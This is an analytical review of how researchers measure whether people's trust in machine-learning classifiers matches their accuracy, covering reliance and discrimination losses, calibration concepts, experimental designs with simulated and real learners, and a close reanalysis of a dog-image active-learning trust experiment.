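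Suppose Ruth and the classifier disagree about 100 letters, 50 typed and 50 handwritten. The classifier is right about 45 of the typed letters and 15 of the handwritten ones, and nothing else about a letter helps to predict who is right. If Ruth always sided with the classifier, she would get 60 right. She would do best by siding with it on typed letters and against it on handwritten ones, which would get 45 + 35 = 80 right. Judging when to side with the classifier can therefore add at most 20 correct letters compared with always siding with it.

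If Ruth sides with the classifier on 40 typed and 10 handwritten letters, her reliance level is 50%, which is ideal, but on average she gets only 68 right. The missing 12 are all discrimination loss. If she instead sides with it on all 50 typed letters and 20 handwritten ones, her reliance level is 70%, which is too high. She gets 72 right, the most anyone could at that level, so the missing 8 are all reliance loss. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the possible gain of 20, which gives a discrimination loss of 0.6 in the first case and a reliance loss of 0.4 in the second.

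Guo and colleagues applied the method to published experiments. In one, by Gagan Bansal and co-workers, people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers did not improve the results, and Bansal and co-workers suspected that the explanations had led people to rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people sided with the AI somewhat too often but lost very little by doing so, and that nearly all of their loss was discrimination loss.

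This matters for rated trust because a single rating can at best correspond to a level of reliance. Someone whose trust exactly matches a classifier's average accuracy may still accept the wrong labels. However, when every example is a different text, the method overestimates how well an ideal decision-maker could do, because it fits that decision-maker to the experiment's own data. Guo and colleagues therefore also made a more cautious estimate, which supported the same conclusions.

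An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how the two losses can get mixed up. Explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people did not become measurably better at telling good advice from bad. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily produce. If an AI is right more often than not, following it more often is enough to raise that share.

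### Accuracy on which examples?

The formulas treat *m* as fixed for a given classifier, but a classifier's accuracy depends on the examples it is tested on. The variation is large in active learning because the query policy selects examples the classifier is likely to get wrong.

Tegen, Davidsson and Persson (2023), in *Human Factors in Interactive Online Machine Learning*, had 18 volunteers teach a classifier to tell cats from dogs. The classifier started untrained and learned from a stream of images. In half of the sessions, the volunteers saw every image. In the others, the program displayed only the images the classifier was uncertain about, as measured by entropy, which averaged 62% of the stream. The classifier was right on 64% of the displayed images and 85% of the withheld ones.

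Weighted by the number of images, the two figures give an accuracy of about 72% on the whole stream. A volunteer who estimated accuracy from the visible predictions, judging each one correctly, would therefore have underrated the classifier by 8 points overall and by 21 on the images it handled alone. By the first formula, a person who is right 95% of the time would also agree with the classifier less often on the displayed images (about 63%) than on the withheld ones (about 82%). Tegen and colleagues did not ask about trust, so it is unknown whether the predictions the volunteers saw lowered their opinion of the classifier.

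The 72% figure includes predictions from early in each session, when the classifier had seen only a few images, so even that figure does not describe the finished classifier. Tegen and colleagues tested the finished classifier on 200 images not used in training.

The same experiment shows that an accepted label may not reflect agreement. The program highlighted its guess for each image, and the volunteers had about four seconds to correct it, with up to nine images on the screen at once. If they changed nothing, the program recorded its own guess as their label and trained on it. With six or nine images, the quality of the labels dropped because people ran out of time. Missed corrections like these count as agreement in any study that looks at how often people change a label, such as the one by Iuzzolino and colleagues, unless participants have ample time to make changes.

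Experimenters also choose which examples people see. The AI in the hotel-review experiment had an accuracy of 86%, but Schemmer and colleagues deliberately showed people equal numbers of its right and wrong predictions, so it was right on 50% of the reviews they saw. It is unclear which percentage an average trust rating of 4.4 should match. The participants saw only those 16 reviews and two practice ones, which is a reason to use 50%. Someone who tests a home-made classifier on a few of their own photos gets yet another figure.

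### Judging a model by whether it agrees

A person who trains a classifier can see its labels and her own, but usually nobody tells her which are right. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) tested whether people without that feedback treat a model's agreement with them as a sign of its accuracy. Participants, who had not trained the model, read profiles from real speed-dating events and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. After each prediction, they saw the model's and could revise their own.

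In the first experiment, 301 people began with 20 cases about which most people felt confident. A pilot study had shown that the majority got 14 of them right and 6 wrong. Lu and Yin wrote the predictions of three models. Each model was right on 14 of the 20 cases, but they differed in how many of the majority's mistakes they repeated. One repeated all 6 and agreed with the majority every time. Another repeated 3 and agreed on 70% of the cases, and the last repeated none and agreed on 40%. The formula with *c* gives these agreement rates for *h* = *m* = 0.7. Individuals sometimes depart from the majority, so participants actually agreed with the models on 90%, 67% and 45% of the cases.

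Everyone then received the same predictions on ten further cases, where people tended to be unsure. Those who had seen the model that agreed with them most followed these predictions more than those who had seen the one that agreed least, even when the predictions were wrong. The difference was 0.34 standard deviations in how often their final answers matched the model's, and 0.49 in how often they switched after an initial disagreement. They also rated their model as more accurate, more reliable and more worthy of trust, although it shared their errors and the other model was equally accurate and could have corrected all six.

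This preference makes sense for someone who believes that she is right 95% of the time and that her errors are independent of the model's, but both beliefs were false. Under those beliefs, solving the first formula for *m* gives a model accuracy of about 95% when agreement is 90%, and about 44% when agreement is 45%.

In their second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 participants after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. From then on, how far participants followed the model depended on the figure they had been told, and earlier agreement with the model had no clear effect of its own. Among those told 80%, people who had agreed with the model more often still considered it more competent and more reliable, and trusted it marginally more, but they did not follow it more.

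People's confidence in their own answers also affects how much they rely on the model. In a third experiment, confident disagreements with the model reduced reliance only if people had also been confident where they agreed with it. This result is weaker than the others because it was not what Lu and Yin had predicted, and because they had to drop 94 of 402 participants, selected by how often they had agreed with the model, to make the groups comparable.

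Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, looked for the same effect in predictions of whether criminal defendants would be arrested again, and mostly did not find it. They trained two real models of equal accuracy. On ten hard cases, the program switched between the models so that the displayed prediction matched the participant's own in nine cases (high agreement), five (medium) or one (low). The 493 participants relied on the model and trusted it about equally in all three conditions. Medium agreement produced somewhat more reliance than low agreement, but only among people who never learned the outcomes, and high agreement did not increase reliance further. Agreement also raised people's confidence in their own predictions, again only when they received no feedback.

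The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Lu and Yin varied agreement on cases where people felt sure, while Fogliato and colleagues varied it on cases where people did not. If a person is close to guessing, *h* is close to 0.5, and agreement carries almost no information about the model. Participants in the study by Fogliato and colleagues were right on 45% of the hard cases, so they had good reason to ignore agreement. They also saw the model's probabilities and knew that these were well calibrated, which gave them a better basis for judging the model. But with about 27 people in each of its 18 conditions, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Lu and Yin found.

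## What a match would be, and which experiments can show one

Ruth's letter classifier is 78% accurate. Suppose she guesses that its accuracy is 77%, her trust rose after an update that improved the classifier, and she accepts most of its right labels and few of its wrong ones. Her trust then matches its performance in three ways, each of which could hold without the others.

- **Level.** Her estimate of the accuracy equals the true accuracy.
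- **Tracking.** Her trust rises and falls with performance, across several systems or over time.
- **Case by case.** She accepts the right outputs and rejects the wrong ones.

Researchers have used "calibration" for all three. Lee and See add two terms, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes levels of capability, and it is poor when a large range of capability maps onto a small range of trust. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part or function of a system, so trust that was specific to each output would match case by case.

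*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) reports that researchers have linked the same measure, the number of times a user follows an AI's predictions, to both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, which are different concepts. A claim that people were "well calibrated" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers compared.

### Only an estimate of accuracy can match in level

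Accuracy is a percentage, so an estimate of it can be correct, too high or too low. Ruth's trust rating of 4 out of 7 can't be judged this way because it corresponds to no particular accuracy. Converting her 4 to 50%, by counting 1 as 0% and 7 as 100%, would assume that she took 7 to mean "always right", which nobody told her.

Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues, in *Do I Trust My Machine Teammate?*, used a different conversion, rescaling each person's ratings so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. They reported that trust came to approximate the system's accuracy. The rescaling makes this result hard to interpret. Their systems were between 30% and 90% accurate. If the best had been only 70% accurate, it would probably still have received people's highest ratings, which would still have been converted to 1.

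*CRiDiT* (2026) describes a program with the same problem. It compares a score for a system's trustworthiness with a separate estimate of the user's trust while the two interact. In every recorded session, it reported too little trust before the user and the system had exchanged any messages, because of how it had set up the two scores. *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring trust, reliance and capability on ratio scales, which have a true zero. That would make the arithmetic valid, but someone would still have to decide how much trust an accuracy of 80% deserves.

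Experimenters can test whether people's level of reliance matches a system's performance if they can work out how much reliance would be ideal. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reviewed 96 papers and found 18 that compared people's reliance with an ideal. In one, by Jensen and colleagues, people looked for dangerous vehicles in images and could hand any image to an automated aid. Given the aid's reliability and the rewards for speed and accuracy, handing over 18 images might be too many and 10 too few. This measure is based on how many images people hand over, regardless of which ones. As Wischnewski and colleagues point out, people may also hand over images simply to save themselves work.

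Trust ratings can at most rise and fall with performance. The most common test in the review was whether people rated a more reliable system higher than a less reliable one. Wischnewski and colleagues describe this as a kind of ordinal matching and consider it a significant limitation that the test is only relative. People may rank two systems correctly and still trust both far too much.

### Two groups and three classifiers

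Suppose two groups of archivists, one in Leeds and one in York, estimate the accuracy of the same three classifiers.

| True accuracy | Leeds estimate | York estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 50% |
| 75% | 72% | 65% |
| 90% | 74% | 80% |

The Leeds group is nearly right about the middle classifier but barely responds to differences in accuracy. The York group underestimates every classifier by 10 points but tracks differences in accuracy perfectly.

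The Leeds and York groups differ in how much their estimates change for each point of true accuracy. This slope is 4/30, or about 0.13, in Leeds and 30/30, or 1, in York. Average error and correlation do not reveal the difference. The average size of the error is 9.7 points in Leeds and 10 points in York, and the correlation between estimated and true accuracy is exactly 1 in both cities because each set of estimates lies on a straight line.

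So it is risky to treat a higher correlation as better calibration, as some of the papers in the review do. Merritt and co-workers, who wrote one of them, use "trust sensitivity" to mean how much a person's trust changes when reliability changes, which is closer to the slope. They also warn that very sensitive people may overreact, which would be a slope above 1 if trust is measured by estimates of accuracy.

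Which group is better calibrated depends on the decision. The Leeds group's estimate is more useful if the middle classifier is the only one available, but the York group's estimates are more useful to an archive that has to choose between two classifiers or notice that an update has made one worse. Under a rule to use any classifier that is at least 70% accurate, the Leeds group would approve all three, including the one at 60%, while the York group would approve only the best and wrongly reject the one at 75%.

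York's error is also easier to correct, since anyone who knows about it can add 10 points. The Leeds estimates have to be stretched by a factor of 7.5, which magnifies their random error too. If one archivist's estimate is off by 2 points, the corrected figure is off by 15.

The table would show less if it listed trust ratings instead of estimates. If York's ratings were 3, 4 and 5 and Leeds's were 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2, York's would clearly be more responsive to accuracy. But the ratings wouldn't show whether York's trust was too low, or whether a one-point change in rating was the right response to a 15-point change in accuracy.

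### Simulated learners

A simulated learner is a system that participants are told is learning from them, but whose outputs the experimenters fixed in advance. Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues (2020), in *In Automation We Trust*, asked people to train an image classifier, then showed them a progress bar for about ten seconds to suggest that it was updating. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, made people wait 45 seconds between rounds for the same reason.

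The deception is meant to hold performance constant. Honeycutt and colleagues explain in their 2026 paper that people in earlier studies preferred systems they could control, but that these people's feedback had also improved those systems. If everyone sees the same outputs, a difference in trust between groups must come from something other than performance, such as the kind of feedback people gave or what the experimenters told them.

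Iuzzolino and colleagues fixed the odds of each output rather than the output itself, which is a slightly weaker control. If each of 25 labels has an 80% chance of being right, the share of right labels varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. This barely affects averages over a hundred people, but one person's rating may reflect a lucky set of labels.

A simulated learner is well suited to showing whether trust changes while accuracy stays the same. It can also show whether participants estimate accuracy too high or too low, since the experimenters know the true figure. It can show whether trust tracks accuracy only if the experimenters script a change in accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues scripted such changes in 2020, using a face detector whose accuracy over three rounds rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80%, or fell from 90% to 70%. Participants noticed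 the direction of the change, but the researchers detected no effect on rated trust.

That null result is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants estimated accuracy after every round but rated their trust only once, at the end, when everyone had seen 18 errors in 90 images. People whose trust depended on the whole session would have had no reason to rate a system whose accuracy rose differently from one whose accuracy fell.

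The main drawback of the method is that participants' teaching has no effect. A participant who carefully corrects every error and then sees just as many in the next round may sense that their corrections were ignored. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research on human teams in which people trusted a decision-making process less when their input was disregarded. An experiment with a simulated learner of constant accuracy may therefore measure the effect of teaching something that doesn't learn, which could lower trust more than ordinary teaching does.

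### Checking that people believed it

How much this matters depends on whether participants believed the system was learning. In the 2026 paper, Honeycutt and colleagues asked participants who had been told it was learning to rate the statement "The system correctly uses my feedback". The average rating was 4.71 out of 7 (standard deviation 1.56), and the researchers concluded that participants on average believed it. But if the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, almost half of these participants chose the neutral point, 4, or lower.

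The statement is also a doubtful test of belief, because someone may be convinced that a system updates but think it updates badly. In the 2020 experiment, people who had watched the accuracy rise agreed with a very similar statement about 0.7 standard deviations more than people who had watched it stay constant, so their answers partly reflected performance.

An open question reveals less to participants. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) reports an experiment in which hidden people played a conversational AI. At the end, the researchers asked participants how they thought the system worked. Two coders independently identified the same 13 people (10.4% of the total) as suspecting a human, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. The same question would suit experiments with a simulated learner. But if one condition produces more sceptics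 than another, excluding them leaves groups that are no longer comparable. Iuzzolino and colleagues describe no check of this kind, so it is unclear how many of their participants thought they were training anything.

### Real learners

With a real learner, the classifier's improvement depends on how well people teach it. This is the situation that matters in practice, but the results are harder to interpret. Suppose 50 people train a classifier for an hour and raise its accuracy from 70% to 85%, while 50 others use the original version. If the trainers report more trust, the reason may be the higher accuracy, the hour of teaching, or both.

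One remedy is what psychologists call a yoked control. Each trainer has a partner who sees the same examples and outputs in the same order but gives no feedback. Because both see the same improvement, a difference in trust between them comes from giving feedback. Comparing trust before and after the improvement then shows whether either person's trust tracks accuracy.

Real learners also produce classifiers of different quality, which lets researchers correlate accuracy with trust across trainers. This works only if accuracy varies enough. If all the classifiers score between 83% and 87%, there is little variation to correlate with trust, and a test on 200 examples can easily be off by 2 or 3 points. Even a clear correlation would be ambiguous, because patient or knowledgeable people may train better classifiers and also be more inclined to trust them.

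Sometimes there is no measure of accuracy independent of the user. Boukhelifa and colleagues mention ReGroup, a tool that learns from a user which of their contacts belong in a group on a social network. The user decides who belongs, so the tool is accurate to the extent that it agrees with the user. For such a tool, trust matches performance if it matches this agreement.

Repeating such experiments is difficult too, because the person and the system adapt to each other. *A Survey of Human-Centered Evaluations in Human-Centered Machine Learning* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2021) lists this among the field's main problems, along with the appeal of novelty and participants' biased answers. Of the papers selected for the survey, 90% reported qualitative evaluations but only 37% reported quantitative measures of the human side, so most of them have no trust score to compare with the system's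 accuracy.

### One system each, or several

In a between-subjects experiment, each person uses one version of a system, and the researchers compare groups. In a within-subjects experiment, each person uses every version. Of the 96 papers that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed, 49 used the between-subjects design, 25 the within-subjects design and 22 a mixture.

Honeycutt and colleagues used a separate group for each version so that experience with one would not affect people's view of another. But people differ in how readily they trust machines, and with only one rating per person, the researchers cannot remove that difference or see whether any individual's trust would have changed with a better system.

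Yu and colleagues used the other design. Thirty people worked as quality inspectors in an imaginary glass factory, using seven warning systems in random order for 30 trials each. The systems' accuracy ranged from 30% to 90% in steps of 10 points. After every trial, people saw whether the glass was really faulty, then estimated the system's accuracy and rated their trust in it. After five trials, the average trust ratings already followed the order of the systems' accuracies, and by the 25th they had stopped changing. Estimates of accuracy were good for the systems at 70% and above. For the three weakest, they were off by more than 10 points but still in the right order.

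When people's estimate of a system's accuracy was 10 points higher, they followed its suggestions only about 5 points more often. When they thought a system was right at most 10% of the time, they still followed it on 45% of the last five trials, although with only two options they should have chosen the other one every time.

These results are a benchmark from conditions that favour a match between trust and performance. The inspectors learned the correct answer after each decision, which people who train a classifier usually don't, and they had not taught the systems anything. They also saw seven systems in a row, which made the differences easier to notice and may have suggested that they were supposed to notice them.

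The table shows which kinds of match each design can test.

| Design | Level of estimates | Tracking | Case by case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated learner, one fixed accuracy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Simulated learner, accuracy differs between groups | Yes | Group averages only | Yes |
| Simulated learner, accuracy varies for each person | Yes | Each person | Yes |
| Real learner, measured once | Yes, with a separate test set | Across trainers, who also differ in other ways | Yes, with an answer key |
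| Real learner, measured after every round | Yes, with a separate test set | Each person, mixed with the effects of practice | Yes, with an answer key |

The last column assumes a task in which people judge single outputs and the judgements are hard enough to get wrong. In the face-detection experiments, Honeycutt and colleagues excluded anyone who recognised fewer than 75% of the detector's errors or fewer than 75% of its correct outputs. Everyone who remained could tell correct outputs from errors fairly well, so the experiments provide little evidence about case-by-case matching. Yet in the 2026 version, these participants thought that accuracy was falling when it stayed at 80%, which shows that a case-by-case match can coexist with poor tracking of accuracy.

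### Group averages and individual people

A difference between group averages may reveal little about individuals. Suppose two groups of 100 people use classifiers that differ in accuracy. The average trust rating is 4.6 in the group with the more accurate classifier and 4.0 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1.3 within each group. If accuracy had no effect on trust, a difference this large would arise by chance with a probability of about 0.001. But which classifier people used explains only 5% of the variation in their ratings. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person with the more accurate classifier would report more trust about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the classifier made no difference.

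Averages can also hide errors in how accurate each person thinks a system is. If a system is 80% accurate, and half of a group estimates 65% while the other half estimates 95%, the average estimate is exactly right even though every person is off by 15 points.

If an experiment leads one group to report more trust than another and also accept more labels, the individuals who trust more are not necessarily the ones who accept more. Iuzzolino and colleagues compared conditions in this way, so we cannot tell from their published averages whether individuals who reported more trust also accepted more labels.

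Trust and agreement can correlate across individuals even when no one's trust responds to the classifier. If Omar gives every classifier a trust rating of 6 and accepts 90% of its labels, while Lena gives every classifier a 3 and accepts 70%, trust and agreement rise together only because the two people differ in temperament.

Repeated measurements allow researchers to separate the two kinds of variation. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) does this by subtracting each person's average trust from that person's trust on each task:

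within-person trust = trust of person *i* on task *t* − average trust of person *i*.

The result is always 0 for Omar and Lena, so their difference in temperament is removed. The remaining variation shows whether the same person hands more work to the AI on tasks where they trust it more than usual. Replacing the amount of work with the classifier's accuracy in each round would directly test whether each person's trust follows that accuracy.

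### Who takes part, and what they stand to lose

Most online experiments on trust recruit crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for small payments. In the review by Wischnewski and colleagues, all but one of the 40 online studies did so, and none of the 96 papers reported a field study. Iuzzolino and colleagues paid $0.50 for a session of five to ten minutes, or $3 to $6 an hour. Workers paid a flat rate earn more per hour if they hurry. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest this as one reason why crowdworkers finished one of their text-classification experiments in 19 minutes on average, while students working for course credit took 24 minutes on a nearly identical one.

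Haste affects the three kinds of match differently. It adds noise to estimates of accuracy, but it can inflate agreement, because wrong labels left uncorrected count as accepted.

Experiments with low stakes may also fail to measure trust. Lee and See's definition of trust requires that the person be vulnerable, and a crowdworker loses nothing if a classifier confuses two breeds of dog. The inspectors in the glass factory gained or lost $100 per decision, but the money was fictitious. People can still estimate accuracy under such conditions, so tests of level are affected least. But what they report as trust may be closer to an opinion of quality, and it might track accuracy more or less closely if mistakes had real consequences for them.

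Participants in these experiments usually have to give feedback, whereas users of real systems often correct an error only when they feel like it. Compulsory feedback ensures that everyone attends to every output, but it may also make correcting errors a chore. Honeycutt and colleagues list compulsory feedback as a limitation in both papers. Optional feedback would be more realistic but harder to analyse, because people who distrust a classifier may correct it more, or give up on it and correct it less. The amount of feedback would then be partly a result of trust as well as a possible cause of it.

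## An experiment that measured trust, deception, collaboration and agreement together

Uncertainty sampling shows people the examples on which a classifier is weakest. Iuzzolino and colleagues suspected that this gives people a poor opinion of a classifier they may later have to use in their work. Their 2020 experiment compared five query policies and recorded participants' rated trust, perceived deception and perceived collaboration, as well as how often they changed the classifier's labels.

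### A classifier built from other people's guesses

Participants trained a simulated learner that sorted photographs of dogs. The researchers picked six breeds, including the Chihuahua and the Saint Bernard, and grouped them into three pairs with enough shared features to be confusing. They copied each photograph at four levels of coarseness, which gave 200 images per pair.

To decide how often the classifier should be right, the researchers asked 120 online workers to label the images without help. Each image received about ten judgements, and the share of correct ones became the classifier's confidence in that image. If eight out of ten workers recognised the dog, the classifier's confidence was 80%, and it had an 80% chance of giving the correct label in the main experiment. Average confidence in the three pairs was 82%, 71% and 81%. Images at 79% or above counted as high-confidence and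 the rest as low-confidence.

This method guaranteed that the classifier's confidence was sound, unlike that of some real classifiers. It also made the classifier unsure about exactly the images people find hard, whereas a real classifier may be unsure about a photograph that any dog owner could easily label.

The main experiment had 605 valid participants, who all went through the same steps:

1. They practised until they had correctly labelled five images of each breed.
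2. They "trained" the classifier on 25 images. Each image appeared with the classifier's label, which they could keep or change.
3. They watched the progress bar while the classifier supposedly updated.
4. They tested the classifier on another 25 images, again keeping or changing each label. They also answered three questions about each image.
5. They filled in a questionnaire of 13 items about the classifier as a whole.

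The query policy determined only which images people saw in step 2, and in what order. One group saw only low-confidence images and another only high-confidence ones. The other three groups saw a random selection from the whole collection, one group in random order, one from low to high confidence, and one from high to low.

Each policy came in seven versions, which differed in how the screen displayed the classifier's confidence during training. One did not display it. The others used a percentage, one bar, two bars, a column of dots with one dot per image, the same column with a curve showing where the dots cluster, or a map that placed similar images close together.

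In the test, participants no longer saw the displays, and everyone's test set drew on the same mixture of high- and low-confidence images. The classifier's expected accuracy was therefore the same for every group, roughly 78% if the test images resembled the whole collection.

### Results by query policy

The table gives the averages for each policy. All ratings are on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Images seen in training | Labels changed in the test | Trust during the test | Trust afterwards | Perceived deception afterwards |
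|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only low-confidence | 22% | 5.23 | 3.98 | 3.38 |
| Low to high | 18% | 5.62 | 4.46 | – |
| Random | 17% | 5.68 | 4.50 | – |
| High to low | 17% | 5.51 | 4.55 | 2.84 |
| Only high-confidence | 11% | 5.89 | 4.87 | 2.88 |

The paper's text gives average perceived deception only for the three policies involved in significant differences. The paper found no significant effect on perceived collaboration and gives no averages for it.

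People who had trained on low-confidence images changed twice as many labels as those who had trained on high-confidence images. They also trusted the classifier less and found it more deceptive. The paper marks the spread around each average with σ, the usual symbol for standard deviation, but values as small as 0.12 must be standard errors. They imply a standard deviation of about 1.3 for the questionnaire scores, so the two groups differed by 0.7 standard deviations in trust afterwards and by 0.4 in perceived deception.

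The other three policies lie between these extremes on label changes and trust, but their order varies. High-to-low queries produced the least trust of the three during the test and the most afterwards. These small differences may well be noise. The researchers analysed about 15,000 ratings from the test as if they were independent, but 25 ratings from one person tend to be similar, so the standard errors are too small. The difference between 11% and 22% of labels changed is large enough to remain clear after a severe correction, but the reported advantage of random over high-to-low queries (5.68 against 5.51) may not be.

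The questionnaire results avoid this problem because each person has only one score per scale. One minor oddity is that their statistical test has 616 residual degrees of freedom, which is more than is possible with 605 people. The analysis may therefore have included some of the 25 participants whom the researchers say they excluded.

How the screen displayed confidence had no reliable effect by itself, but it seemed to matter in combination with the policy. After high-confidence training, people changed 8% of labels if they had seen the map and 14% if they had seen the dots with a curve. After low-confidence training, they changed 20% with no display and 25% with a single bar. Each of the 35 combinations had only about 17 people, so these figures are much less certain than the averages for each policy.

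### More trust and agreement at the same accuracy

Trust and agreement differed in the same direction between the two extreme policies, while the classifier's expected accuracy stayed the same. With about 120 people per policy, chance differences in the labels drawn largely average out, so they can't explain an 11-point gap in label changes.

The high-confidence group may have trusted the classifier too much. If about 22 of every 100 test labels were wrong, people who changed only 11 would have left at least 11 wrong labels in place. The low-confidence group changed 22, which is about the right number, but not necessarily the right labels.

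But the design of the simulated classifier makes this conclusion doubtful. Its probability of being right about an image, *p*, was the share of workers who had been right about the same image, so a typical participant and the classifier were equally good at every image. If their errors on a given image are independent, then

probability that only the person is right = p(1 − p) = probability that only the classifier is right.

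When a typical participant disagreed with a label, changing it was as likely to make a correct label wrong as to fix a wrong one. Unless such participants could tell which of their own judgements were better, they would on average reach the same final accuracy whether they changed many labels or few, so no level of agreement was ideal for them. The paper does not report how many of each group's changes were correct, so it is unclear whether either group handled the labels better.

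The same reasoning suggests that even the least trusting group relied on the classifier. Someone who labelled an image without looking at the classifier's answer would agree with it with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², or 0.68 for an image with *p* = 0.8. The average over the whole collection is about 0.7, so people judging independently would have changed roughly 30% of the labels. The low-confidence group changed 22%. Either they gave the displayed labels some weight or they were better at recognising dogs than the workers in the preliminary study.

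### How independent the measures are

Part of the match between trust and agreement during the test comes from how the researchers measured trust. For each image, they averaged the answers to three questions: how far people agreed with the classification, how confident they were in their own decision to keep or change it, and how confident they were in the system's classification. The first question overlaps with the behaviour it is supposed to predict. The second hardly measures trust in the classifier, because someone who is certain that a label is wrong would report high confidence in their decision to change it.

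A rough calculation suggests that the overlap explains less than half of the 0.66 difference between the extreme policies. Suppose people rate their agreement 6 when they keep a label and 2 when they change it. A group that changes 11 percentage points more labels would then score 0.44 lower on that question and 0.15 lower on the average of all three questions. If the group's confidence in the system's classification drops by the same amount, the difference in the average doubles to 0.29.

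The researchers also excluded anyone whose stated agreement contradicted their choices on two or more test images. This is a sensible way to catch people who click at random, but it also removes people whose words and behaviour differ for other reasons. This rule and another that excluded people who had reversed every label in training removed only 25 of 630 participants in total, so they can't have changed the averages much. The exclusions would matter more for a correlation between trust and agreement across individuals, which the paper does not report.

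Trust measured afterwards is better evidence. People answered three items once about the classifier as a whole, and their trust still differed by 0.89 points between the extreme policies. The measure's reliability was only about 0.65, but low reliability would tend to hide such a difference rather than create it.

The paper is less clear about which policies differed from each other. According to the text, trust afterwards was significantly lower with low-confidence queries than with each of the other policies, but a figure caption instead contrasts the high-confidence policy with all the others. The published averages and standard errors support the text, because the high-confidence policy led the three middle policies by only 0.32 to 0.41 points, too little to be significant in a comparison of five groups.

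### Perceived deception and perceived collaboration

The low-confidence group rated the classifier as more deceptive than the high-confidence group did, with averages of 3.38 and 2.88. Both are below the neutral point of 4, so low-confidence queries made people less sure that the system was honest but did not persuade them, on average, that it was deceptive. One sentence in the paper's discussion attributes the sense of deception and the lower trust to the high-confidence policy, but this must be a mistake, since the results and conclusion attribute both to low-confidence queries.

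The classifier never learned from participants' labels under any policy, so it misled all of them equally. The difference in perceived deception therefore can't reflect a difference in how much the system deceived people, and a developer who saw only the two averages would have no reason to think one version was more deceptive than the other.

The ratings also may not measure deception in particular. Iuzzolino and colleagues adapted the Jian scale, which has five negative items, and dropped at least the one about harmful outcomes. Their deception scale has six items, so they must have added or moved some. A reliability of 0.65 over six items implies an average correlation between items of only about 0.24, so people who marked the classifier as deceptive were only slightly more likely to agree with the other five statements. The higher score might come mostly from wariness after seeing many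 doubtful labels, and there are no separate results for "deceptive" and "underhanded" to check this.

The absence of an effect on perceived collaboration is harder to interpret. In one respect the result is correct, because no participant's labels influenced the classifier. But participants didn't know this, and the policies gave them different reasons to believe they had helped. Those who moved from low-confidence training images to the mixed test would have seen the classifier make fewer mistakes after its supposed update, while those who moved from high-confidence images would have seen it make more. If perceived collaboration depended on visible improvement, the low-confidence group should have reported more collaboration.

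Perceived collaboration may not have depended on query policy, or the experiment may have missed the difference. With about 120 people per policy and five groups to compare, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of almost half a standard deviation or more. It would have had about a 40% chance of missing a difference as large as the one in perceived deception. A large effect of query policy on perceived collaboration is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is possible.

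### First impressions or a poor sample

Iuzzolino and colleagues suggest that anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first information one receives, may explain the results. People who see confident classifications at the start would form a good opinion of the classifier and keep it. As evidence, the researchers note that high-to-low queries led to more trust during the test than low-confidence queries did.

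That comparison mixes the effect of order with the effect of which images people saw, because the high-to-low group saw many high-confidence images and the low-confidence group saw none. Comparing high-to-low with low-to-high queries is a better test, because both draw on the same collection and differ only in order. If anchoring were at work, trust would be higher when the confident images came first, but order made hardly any difference. Trust was slightly lower in the high-to-low group during the test (5.51 against 5.62) and 0.09 points higher afterwards, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The groups changed 17% and 18% of the labels.

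The researchers recognise that random order doesn't fit their explanation either, since it produced more trust during the test than both sorted orders. They suggest that random order draws attention to the differences between images, while sorted order emphasises similarities and so strengthens anchoring.

A simpler explanation is that people judged the classifier by how many mistakes they had seen. If the confidence scores were roughly bell-shaped, they would average about 65% among the low-confidence images and 91% among the high-confidence images. The low-confidence group would then have seen about nine wrong labels in training, the high-confidence group about two, and the other three groups five or six each. This predicts the pattern in the table, with one policy at the bottom, one at the top and three close together in the middle.

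Participants did not know the correct labels, so they may have reacted to disagreement rather than to error. The formula for agreement implies that someone judging alone would disagree with about 11 of the 25 labels in the low-confidence group and 4 in the high-confidence group. Lu and Yin found that disagreement can lower trust even when accuracy is equal. The low-confidence images were also harder for people, who may have blamed the classifier for a frustrating task. The experiment can't separate these possibilities because wrong labels, disagreement and difficulty increased together.

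Judging a classifier by an unrepresentative sample does not require psychological bias. *Trade-offs in Sampling and Search for Early-stage Interactive Text Classification* (Levonian, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found a similar error in cross-validation, a standard statistical method. The study simulated a user who labelled Amazon reviews ten at a time, up to 200, and trained a real classifier after each batch. It then compared the classifier's true F1, measured on 10,000 other reviews, with a cross-validation estimate from the labelled ones. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the classifier's positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds.

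With uncertainty sampling, the estimate ended up more than 0.1 too low on three of the four tasks and too high on the fourth, where only 6% of reviews belonged to the category. In a typical run on one of the three, recognising book reviews, the estimate fell as more labels came in. A person who relied on the queried examples could make the same mistakes even if they calculated correctly.

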